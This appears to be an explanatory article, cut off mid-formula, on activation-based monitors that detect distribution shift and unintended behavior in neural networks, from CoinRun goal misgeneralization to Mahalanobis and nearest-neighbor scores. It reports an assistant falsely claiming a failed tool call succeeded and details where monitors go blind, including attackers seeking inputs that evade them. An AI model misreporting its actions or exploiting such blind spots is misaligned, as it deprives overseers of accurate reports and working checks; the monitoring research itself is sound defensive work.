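# Monitoring a neural network's intermediate layers for distribution shift that leads to unintended behavior

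## What the monitor reads and what it should warn of

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on a collection of examples. On inputs unlike those examples, the network may still work as its designers intended, but it may also break down or act competently toward a goal that nobody wanted. One proposed safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate program that reads the numbers the network computes between input and output and raises an alarm when they look unlike those produced by training inputs. Researchers have built such monitors for image classifiers, game-playing agents, robots and language models.

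### Layers, activations and the training distribution

A network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, usually sets the negative results to zero, and passes the new list on. The list a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), for example, trained a small network to play the video game CoinRun and examined its layers in *Understanding RL Vision*. The game's character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, dodging enemies and circular saws, to collect a coin. The network's input is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three color values each, or 12,288 numbers. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the picture. They are followed by a layer of 256 numbers,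 a layer of 512, and an output layer of ten. Nine of the outputs set the probabilities of the nine possible actions, and the tenth estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level.

In this network, the early layers seemed to respond mostly to memorized color patterns. The third convolutional layer, in the middle, responded to coins, saws and enemies, while the later layers seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher. A common place to attach a monitor is the penultimate layer, the layer of 512 numbers just before the output. Language models have the same structure, except that their input is text and each layer computes an activation for every word or piece of a word. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers.

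The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including how often it yields each kind of example. For CoinRun, this source is code that generates every level at random. A fresh level from that code is new to the agent but still in-distribution (ID). If someone changes the code so that it produces levels it could not have produced before, those levels are out-of-distribution (OOD).

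Photographs and conversations have no such code to consult, so the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is blurry. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. Which of the brightened images count as out-of-distribution depends on the threshold one chooses.

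### Three kinds of shift

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs $x$, that leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer $y$, unchanged. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass might be given one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct answer is still "dog". A comparable example for language models comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026), which machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The conversations are still harmless, although their words look nothing like the training data.

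A semantic shift changes what the input contains or means. Tamang and colleagues describe it as a change in the relation $P(y \mid x)$, as when a classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat" receives a fox. In a language-model case from Feng and colleagues, an assistant can call outside software, for example to add a task to a to-do list. These calls always succeed in the training conversations, so a few words of error message in the test conversations are enough to create a new situation. The assistant then tells the user that the failed call worked.

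Both kinds of change can happen at once. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example of an unknown category is a bicycle, and its example of familiar categories under new conditions is night-time driving, so a bicycle at night would involve both changes.

In an adversarial shift, someone chooses the change in order to cause an error. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that induces misclassification or misbehavior in a deployed model. For example, changing the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier label it "truck". With language models, a common form is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around restrictions on the model's output. The category overlaps with the others. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*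 (2021) classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift, since the altered photograph still shows a cat. Guérin and colleagues treat them as a separate category because of the malicious intent. That seems the better choice for monitoring, because an attacker who knows about the monitor, unlike a natural cause of shift such as fog, can look for inputs that cause an error without triggering a warning.

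These definitions come from classification and fit agents less well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reports a division for agents between shifts in what the sensors deliver, such as a change from day to night, and shifts in how the environment works, such as a change in tire friction. An object that has moved to a new place is hard to classify, because the physics is the same, every part of the picture is familiar, and the rule "reach the object" still holds. The move is best counted as a semantic shift, since it changes the right action at a given point in the level.

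### A competent agent with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows why the moved object matters. The researchers trained CoinRun agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that actions leading to reward become more frequent. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. In every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agents reached it reliably. When the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot instead, the agents still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran straight past the coin to the wall at the end.

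The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount on every training level, and going right is probably easier to learn. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned "go right" rather than "go to the wall". Agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

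Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward $R'$ different from the intended reward $R$. With a badly specified reward, by contrast, the agent would score well while doing something its designers dislike.

The contrast is with a failure of capability, where the agent dies, gets stuck or wanders about. To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the agent's path through the environment:

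$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$ and gives the probability of the path if an agent pursuing one of them produced it. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules from observation to action with no goal. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

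The definition of goal-directedness was tested on simulated paths in a grid of squares. It gave paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave paths that followed a memorized route and moved at random elsewhere a probability of 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in a game like CoinRun, goal-directedness is judged by watching what the agent does.

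Competence on unfamiliar inputs does not seem to be limited to one game. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one or two goal objects in mazes, then ran them in mazes with pairs of objects, some in colors and shapes absent from training. They fitted one score per object to each agent's choices. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents had consistent preferences, though nothing in training had fixed what those should be. A safeguard that checks for clumsy or erratic behavior would flag little in such agents, which is a reason to monitor the activations instead.

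### Four cases, two of them wrong

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on every out-of-distribution input and on no other. An input can be in or out of distribution, and the network's behavior on it can be intended or unintended, which gives four combinations.

| Input | Behavior | In CoinRun | In a language model | The detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Intended | Coin at the far right; the agent collects it | Ordinary question, harmless answer | Silent, rightly |
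| Familiar | Unintended | Coin at the far right; the agent jumps into a saw | Harmful answer of a kind found in the training data | Silent, a miss |
| Unfamiliar | Intended | Coin moved, but in the agent's path; the agent collects it | Harmless conversation in Swahili | Alarm, a false one |
| Unfamiliar | Unintended | Coin moved; the agent runs past it | A call to software fails; the assistant reports success | Alarm, rightly |

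So even the perfect detector gets only two of the four right.

Networks can fail on familiar inputs. The network that Hilton and colleagues trained failed about one in 200 levels, all from the same random generator as its training levels. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a saw, and the agent was already in the air when the saw came back into view. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Hodge and colleagues trace such errors to the model and its training. For example, a car's sign detector may not have learned a particular traffic sign, despite having good pictures of it, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

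Guérin and colleagues have a name for what a monitor should really catch. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the scope of the model is the set of inputs where the two agree:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

Everything else is out-of-model-scope, which in the table means both rows with unintended behavior, whether or not the input is familiar. Scope is specific to a model, so a second network trained on the same data will make different mistakes and have a different scope, even though the training distribution is the same. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for detecting these errors. The discussion of how to choose thresholds covers their experiments on how good a stand-in it is.

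A classifier that can only answer "dog" or "cat" is always wrong about a fox, so an alarm on a new class is never false, and that half of the mismatch disappears. Agents and language models can still behave correctly on shifted inputs, so an alarm on them can be false. A single error is also harder to define for an agent. If the coin in a level has been moved, running right is still correct until the agent reaches the coin, so most of the early frames in a failed episode are within scope.

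### Detectors, probes and how to score them

The two main ways to turn activations into an alarm are anomaly detectors and probes. An anomaly detector needs only activations from acceptable inputs, and it scores how unusual a new activation is compared with them. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations, such as those from honest and deceptive answers. It can therefore target the unintended behavior itself, but its builder must already have examples of that behavior.

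Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guard model, a full language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Like a probe, it depends on labels. All the calls to outside software in its training data were harmless, and it rated the assistant's lie about the failed call as safe. An OOD detector flagged the same conversation because the error message was new.

Either kind of monitor produces a score and raises an alarm when the score is above some threshold. In the following invented example, an anomaly detector gives each of ten CoinRun episodes a score from 1 to 10.

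| Level | What the agent does | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Collects the coin | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Ordinary | Hits a saw | 5 |
| Coin moved | Runs past it | 7, 8, 10 |
| Coin moved | Collects it because it lies in the way | 9 |

Six episodes went well and four went badly. With the threshold at 6.5, the alarm sounds for scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10. Recall, the share of bad inputs that raise an alarm, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable inputs that raise one, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 also catches the saw, but it raises an alarm for the ordinary level with score 6, which doubles the FPR to 33%.

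The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a random bad input scores above a random good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The ten episodes form 24 pairs of one bad and one good episode. The bad episode scores higher in 20 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

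If the same ten scores are judged by whether they separate moved coins from ordinary levels, the AUROC is exactly 1, since every moved coin scores above every ordinary level. Nothing about the detector has changed, only the definition of "bad". A published AUROC therefore means little until one knows which question the researchers scored. (Whether the alarm at 9 is really false is arguable. The agent got the coin by luck, and a cautious operator might be glad of the warning.)

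Feng and colleagues measure the false positive rate (FPR) on safe, in-distribution conversations. They set the threshold so that 1% of these score above it, then report recall on the unsafe ones. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but the 1% does not include false alarms on harmless, unfamiliar inputs, so they test the Swahili conversations separately. By the same convention, the threshold of 6.5 in the CoinRun example has an FPR of zero.

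All of this assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar activations, and they may not. Feng and colleagues point out that a network's internal representations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant during training, as the coin's position was in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues compared pictures with and without a coin and found no discernible difference in the network's estimate of future reward. But that estimate is an output, and an earlier layer may still respond to the coin. Hilton and colleagues found that a middle layer did respond to coins in a different network, whose training levels also had the coin at the end. How often unfamiliar activations coincide with unintended behavior therefore needs to be measured, and may depend on the layer, the score and the kind of shift.

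## Turning one layer's activations into a score

To build an anomaly detector for one layer, one needs trusted data, meaning inputs on which someone has checked that the network behaves acceptably. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the trusted inputs, with its weights frozen, and record the layer's activation for each.
2. Reduce each recording to a list of fixed length, usually by averaging over the positions in a picture or the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. This is called pooling.
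3. Fit a description of what these lists normally look like, such as their average and their spread.
4. Put each new input through the first two steps and measure how badly the result fits the description.

For a CoinRun agent, step 1 might record the 512 activations of the penultimate layer for each of 10,000 frames from ordinary levels. Step 2 is skipped because that layer has no positions to average over. If some of the trusted frames show the agent jumping into a saw, they become part of the description of normal activations, and the detector will tend not to flag similar frames.

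### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance scores a new activation by how far it is from the average trusted one, measured in units of the usual spread in that direction. This scaling is needed because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same Euclidean distance can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. On trusted data their mean is (0, 0), their variances are 4 and 0.25, and they are uncorrelated. One new input produces the activation (3, 0) and another produces (0, 1.5). The second is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, however, so the first point is 1.5 standard deviations out and the second is 3. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

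$$\frac{3^2}{4}=2.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.5^2}{0.25}=9.$$

If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a normal input scores at least $s$ with probability $e^{-s/2}$. This probability is about 0.32 for the first point's score and 0.011 for the second's. A threshold of 6, which about 5% of normal inputs would exceed, flags only the second point.

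For an activation $z$ with $D$ numbers, the spread is a $D \times D$ covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variances, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. From $N$ trusted activations $z_i$, one estimates

$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The score then follows from the Gaussian density. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives

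$$-2\log p(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)+\log|\Sigma|+D\log 2\pi .$$

Only the first term, the squared Mahalanobis distance, depends on $z$, so ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

Correlations between the numbers change little. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the distance along the eigenvectors $v_d$ of $\Sigma$, which are perpendicular directions in which the trusted activations vary independently of one another to first order, with variances $\lambda_d$:

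$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}, \qquad l_d=v_d^\top(z-\mu).$$

This is the calculation from the two-number example, with rotated axes and one term per direction.

### One mean or one per class

The activations of an image classifier form a cluster for each class, and the overall mean may lie in empty space between the clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore computed a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. They kept a single covariance matrix, estimated from each activation's deviation from its own class mean, and scored an input by its distance to the nearest class:

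$$s(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Their argument for the Gaussian starts from the classifier's output layer. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for all classes and cancels when one compares them. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, so the class probabilities have the same form as the softmax, the standard output layer of a classifier. Lee and colleagues concluded that the activations of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This is weak evidence, because one can multiply all the class densities by the same function of $z$ without changing the class probabilities. The output layer therefore constrains only how the classes differ, but anomaly detection depends on how common $z$ is overall. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) also reports that each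 class's activations failed a statistical test of normality.

The score was still useful. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers, setting the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. The classifier's own confidence caught 32.5% of the house numbers, compared with 54.5% for the Mahalanobis score. They raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96.4% by also combining several layers and nudging each input in the direction that lowers its score, to separate normal inputs from the rest. They tuned both additions on samples of the images they wanted to detect, but someone building a monitor often won't have such samples.

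One can also fit a separate covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ to each class, as Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) do in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, a study of chest X-rays. This suits classes whose clusters differ in shape, but it leaves fewer examples for each fit. The term $\log|\Sigma_c|$ also no longer cancels. A class with a wide spread then has a small distance to almost every input, and one has to add $\log|\Sigma_c|$ to each distance to recover a ranking by probability.

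Agents and language models usually have no ready-made classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) found that on image classifiers, a single Gaussian fitted without labels does almost as well as one Gaussian per class. So the lack of classes is probably not a serious obstacle.

### What goes wrong in the fit

**Too few samples.** $N$ activations span at most $N-1$ directions around their mean. The ImageNet classifier that Sun and colleagues used has 2,048 numbers in its penultimate layer and about 1,000 training images per class, so a separate covariance matrix for one class would have zero variance in more than half of its directions and therefore no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the problem is common even with a shared matrix, and that the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions with no variance.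 In *VLA-FAIL*, a failure detector for robots, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) instead add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance, giving $\Sigma+\lambda I$.

The two remedies can give opposite results. Suppose the second number in the two-number example had been exactly 0 on all trusted data. With the pseudo-inverse, the point (0, 1.5) scores 0, because it deviates only in the direction that the pseudo-inverse ignores. With $\lambda=0.01$, it scores 225. The pseudo-inverse misses any anomaly that appears only in a direction in which the trusted data didn't vary, while adding $\lambda$ may flag harmless variation that the trusted sample happened not to include.

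Some of the problem remains even with more samples than dimensions. With 1,000 Gaussian samples in 512 dimensions, fresh normal inputs score on average about twice as high as the samples used for the fit. A threshold chosen on those same samples would raise far too many false alarms, so the builder should set it on trusted inputs kept out of the fit. Frames from a game make this worse because neighboring frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them may amount to only a few hundred independent samples.

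Squared Mahalanobis distance can miss a large change in the one direction that matters, because it also adds up the ordinary variation in every other direction. Under a well-fitted Gaussian with 512 dimensions, the squared distance of a normal input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An anomaly that moves the activation by five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25, which is less than one standard deviation of the score.

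Ren and colleagues saw this effect in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and tested on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The new images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total score, they scored about the same as normal images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept only the most useful directions, chosen using OOD examples, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best 32 directions for one set of OOD images made detection worse on two others, so someone who doesn't know what shift to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

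**Activation length.** The length, or norm, of an activation is its ordinary distance from zero. If a class's activations followed a Gaussian in many dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image classifiers the lengths vary much more, both within a class and between classes. Long activations then get high scores and short ones get low scores, whether or not the input is familiar. A plain black image can produce activations so short that it is scored as normal.

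Their correction divides every activation by its length, $\hat z=z/\lVert z\rVert$, both when fitting and when scoring. On 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the uncorrected distance failed on 5 kinds in one network, 10 in another and 14 in a third, while the corrected distance failed on none. In 41 of 44 networks, the correction also reduced the share of OOD photographs missed. However, the corrected distance cannot detect an anomaly that changes only the length of an activation.

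**Pooling.** Averaging over tokens dilutes a signal confined to a few of them. If 3 tokens in a 1,000-token text are each shifted by ten standard deviations in some direction, the average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the tokens vary independently, the averages of normal texts have a standard deviation of about 0.032 in the same units, so the shifted text looks ordinary. In real text the tokens share a topic and a style, which makes normal averages vary more and the shift even harder to detect.

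Scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score avoids the dilution. Seligmann and colleagues do this for robots. In the example, each shifted token would score about 100 in the affected direction, compared with around 11 for the highest of 1,000 normal tokens. But the highest score grows with the length of the text, so a threshold set on short texts will raise false alarms on long ones.

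The same problem occurs with images. Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted gray squares onto X-rays, covering 10%, 7.5% or 5% of the image, and averaged the activations over positions. Smaller squares were harder to detect. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) avoids pooling by scoring each image position against a library of normal activations.

Averaging a convolutional layer's activations over positions can nearly remove the signal from a moved object, not just dilute it. A coin in a new place activates the same detectors at a different position, so the average barely changes. A monitor on the pooled activations would probably miss the change that makes the CoinRun agent fail, even though that change is clear in the unpooled activations.

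### Other descriptions of normal

Ren and colleagues address irrelevant directions with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit a second Gaussian to all the trusted data, ignoring the classes, and subtract its distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$ from the distance $\mathrm{MD}_c$ to each class:

$$s(z)=\min_c\,[\mathrm{MD}_c(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)].$$

Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute almost equally to both distances and cancel, so the method assumes that anomalies show up in the directions that separate the known classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. On user requests outside the categories an assistant was built to handle, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 with the language model BERT as originally trained. After further training on the task itself, both distances reached 0.98, and the advantage mostly disappeared in the other tests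 too, except one on DNA sequences. Without classes, the two Gaussians are identical and every input scores zero, so the method can't detect anomalies in this form.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) corrects the Mahalanobis distance differently, by dynamically adjusting the fitted covariance matrix. On a small classifier, this raised the distance's average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80 for OOD images that closely resemble the training data.

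Nearest-neighbor scoring does without a Gaussian. Sun and colleagues store the trusted activations, each divided by its length, and score a new one by its distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$s(z)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

Normal activations may form clusters of any shape, but the method assumes that ordinary distance is meaningful and that one cutoff suits every region. On an ImageNet classifier, skipping the division by length increased the share of OOD images missed by 61 percentage points. Storing activations for only a random 1% of the training images, with $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, led the method to miss only slightly more OOD images (39.2%, compared with 38.5% for the full set).

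The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, drops the assumption of a single cutoff. It first estimates the density around a point as the inverse of the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors $N_k(z)$. (To steady the estimate, the distance to a neighbor counts as at least that neighbor's distance to its own $k$-th neighbor.) The score compares this density, $\rho(z)$, with the densities around the neighbors:

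$$\mathrm{LOF}(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(z)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(z)} .$$

A local outlier factor near 1 is normal, and a much larger value means the point is more isolated than its neighbors are. The same gap of 0.5 can therefore be suspicious beside a tight cluster but harmless inside a loose one. This approach assumes that local density matters more than absolute distance. But in one comparison by Sun and colleagues, the local outlier factor missed 40% of OOD images on a CIFAR-10 classifier, while the plain nearest-neighbor distance missed 11%.

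Deep SVDD, from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, trains a new network $\phi$ with weights $W$ to send all normal inputs close to a fixed point $c$:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac1n\sum_{i}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and the second term keeps the weights small. The score is the squared distance to $c$. To monitor an existing network, one would use its recorded activations as the inputs $x_i$. The assumption is that whatever normal inputs have in common is missing from anomalies. But the network can also reach a perfect result by sending every possible input to $c$, in which case the score is always zero. To prevent this collapse, Ruff and colleagues fix $c$ near the average output of the untrained network and remove the constants, called biases, that each layer would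 otherwise add. They also avoid functions with a bounded output between layers. These restrictions may in turn limit what the network can learn.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a count based on a sparse autoencoder. This is an additional network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on input $x$, and $T$ is the trusted data, the score is

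$$s(x)=\#\{\,j : f_j(x)>0 \text{ and } f_j(x')=0 \text{ for all } x'\in T\,\}.$$

This score assumes that an anomaly activates some feature that never appeared on trusted data. New combinations of familiar features and familiar features at unusual strengths both score zero. If the trusted set is small, many harmless but rare features count as new. An advantage is that a person can look up which features caused an alarm.

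### How to choose

Müller and Hein provide the widest comparison for image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution (OOD) images missed when 95% of normal images pass, averaged over five sets of OOD images.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, divided by length | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
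| ResNet-50, trained to group images of a class together | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B, trained with the "augreg" recipe | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 54.3 |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 48.9 |

The ResNet-50 result suggests that much of the nearest-neighbor method's advantage on some networks comes from dividing activations by their length, since the Mahalanobis distance performs about as well with the same step added. ViT-B is an exception because its activation lengths already vary about as little as a Gaussian predicts, so they need no correction.

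A reasonable default is therefore to divide each activation vector by its length and then compute its Mahalanobis distance, with one mean per class where there are classes and a single mean otherwise. The builder can check two of this method's assumptions without OOD examples. First, they can compare the spread of activation lengths with the spread in samples drawn from the fitted Gaussian; if they match, dividing by length is unnecessary. Second, they can check which held-out normal inputs cause false alarms. If the fit is good, the false alarms should be spread evenly over the classes. For SwinV2-B, they came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes without dividing by length and from 728 with it.

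Nearest neighbors is the simpler choice when there are too few trusted samples to estimate a covariance matrix, because it doesn't require inverting one. The local outlier factor is worth trying when the trusted data mix very common situations with rare but legitimate ones. Relative Mahalanobis suits a network that has known classes and has not been trained further on the task. Deep SVDD is harder to justify for a network that already has informative activations, because it requires extra training and can collapse.

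Tuning the choice of score on a few known anomalies is risky, because Li and colleagues found that the directions that exposed one shift obscured others. The choice may matter less for language models, where Johnston and colleagues found that several of these scores succeed and fail on the same tasks.

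## Choosing between early, middle and late layers

Monitors usually use the penultimate layer, but a score can be computed from any layer's activations. Although in theory an earlier layer is never a worse choice than a later one, in practice the best layer depends on the shift. For some shifts, the penultimate layer is among the worst.

### The information argument

The best possible detector on the full activation of an early layer is at least as good as the best possible one on a later layer. The network computes the later activation $z_b$ from the early activation $z_a$ using the same function for every input, $z_b=g(z_a)$. For any detector $s(z_b)$ on the later layer, the detector $s(g(z_a))$ uses only the early layer and gives each input the same score as $s(z_b)$, so it has the same AUROC. The best early detector can be better when $g$ discards information. For example, if a layer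 sets negative results to zero, −1 and −5 both become 0, and no later detector can distinguish them.

Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Write $Y$ for whether the input is acceptable and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(Y;z_b)\le I(Y;z_a)\le I(Y;x).$$

This does not by itself justify ignoring the activations and monitoring the raw input $x$, because the detector $s(g(z_a))$ contains a copy of the network's remaining layers, while the detectors people actually fit to an early layer are far simpler.

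Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Unlike mutual information, it can increase as a network processes its input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted text, which reveals as much about its topic as the original does, but only to a reader who can decrypt it.

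The Mahalanobis distance is a very limited reader, since it uses only a mean and a covariance matrix. Suppose an early layer has three numbers, each either 1 or −1, and normal inputs always have an even number of −1s. The four normal combinations are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If they are equally common, every number has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. The squared distance is then 3 for every combination, normal or not, and the AUROC is 0.5. A later layer that multiplies the three numbers gives 1 for every normal input and −1 for every anomaly. It contains less information than the early layer, but the detector can use what is there. (Nearest neighbors would solve this case at the early layer too, though probably not if a few hundred irrelevant numbers varied alongside the three.)

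Early layers can also do worse because they respond to lighting, background and camera angle, which change for harmless reasons. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, ordinary variation gave the score a standard deviation of 32, which hid an anomaly that added 25 to the squared distance. If a later layer drops most of the harmless variation and keeps 50 directions, including the anomalous one, the standard deviation falls to 10, and the same anomaly raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations.

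The third reason is that monitors rarely read a layer's full activation. Suppose an early layer detects coins at two positions, and the coin is always at the second one in training, which gives (0, 1). Moving the coin to the first position gives (1, 0), which has the same average, so a monitor that averages the two positions can't detect the move. A later layer that subtracts the first number from the second gives 1 for the usual position and −1 for the moved coin. In language models, a token's later activations similarly draw on other tokens in the text, so a monitor that reads only the last token may find information in a late layer that an early layer held at other tokens.

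This also limits the theorem in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) that a detector on only early or only late features misses a shift confined to the other. A detector on late features does miss a shift confined to early ones. But a shift can be confined to late features only in the sense that pooled early activations don't show it. With full activations this can't happen, because if the distribution of the early activations $z_a$ is unchanged, so is that of the late activations $g(z_a)$.

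### Distances fitted throughout an X-ray classifier

Anthony and Kamnitsas, who used gray squares to show how pooling dilutes a small anomaly, tested in 2023 where in a network the Mahalanobis distance works best. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional classifier, to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They then recorded the pooled activation after every operation, fitted a mean and covariance matrix per class at each point, and computed the AUROC for detecting X-rays with a gray square pasted in.

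The squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and the last hidden layer worked poorly for them. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. When the researchers fitted a weighted sum of all the layers' distances to detect one of these marks, it became worse at detecting the other.

Detection also tended to improve right after the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This step can remove information but can't add any, so when detection improved there, a simple detector was doing better with less information.

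To test more realistic shifts, Anthony and Kamnitsas hand-labeled half of the collection's frontal X-rays by whether they showed a pacemaker or another device. They trained classifiers to recognize fluid around the lungs on X-rays without devices, then tested the detectors on patients with pacemakers. In another experiment, they trained only on men and tested on women. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18.

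| Score | Unseen pacemakers | Unseen sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier's own confidence | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Sum of the distances at all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The last row shows the result one could get by already knowing the right layer, since the researchers picked that layer using the same images they wanted to detect. Even so, the gap between this result and the last hidden layer's is large, and a second network, VGG16, showed the same pattern (0.558 and 0.764 for pacemakers, 0.552 and 0.763 for sex).

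Only the artificial squares were easiest to detect in early layers, so this result doesn't support choosing early layers in general. The real shifts, pacemakers and unseen sex, were easiest to detect deep in the network, though not at its very end. When the researchers divided ResNet18 into four parts, pacemakers were easiest to detect in the last part and unseen sex in the third, though the third part's lead over the fourth was under one percentage point in one version of the test. In VGG16, both shifts were easiest to detect in the last part.

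The four parts were the basis for a detector at each of several depths. Within part $b$, which contains the set of layers $L_b$, the score is

$$s_b(x)=\sum_{\ell\in L_b}\frac{s_\ell(x)-m_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

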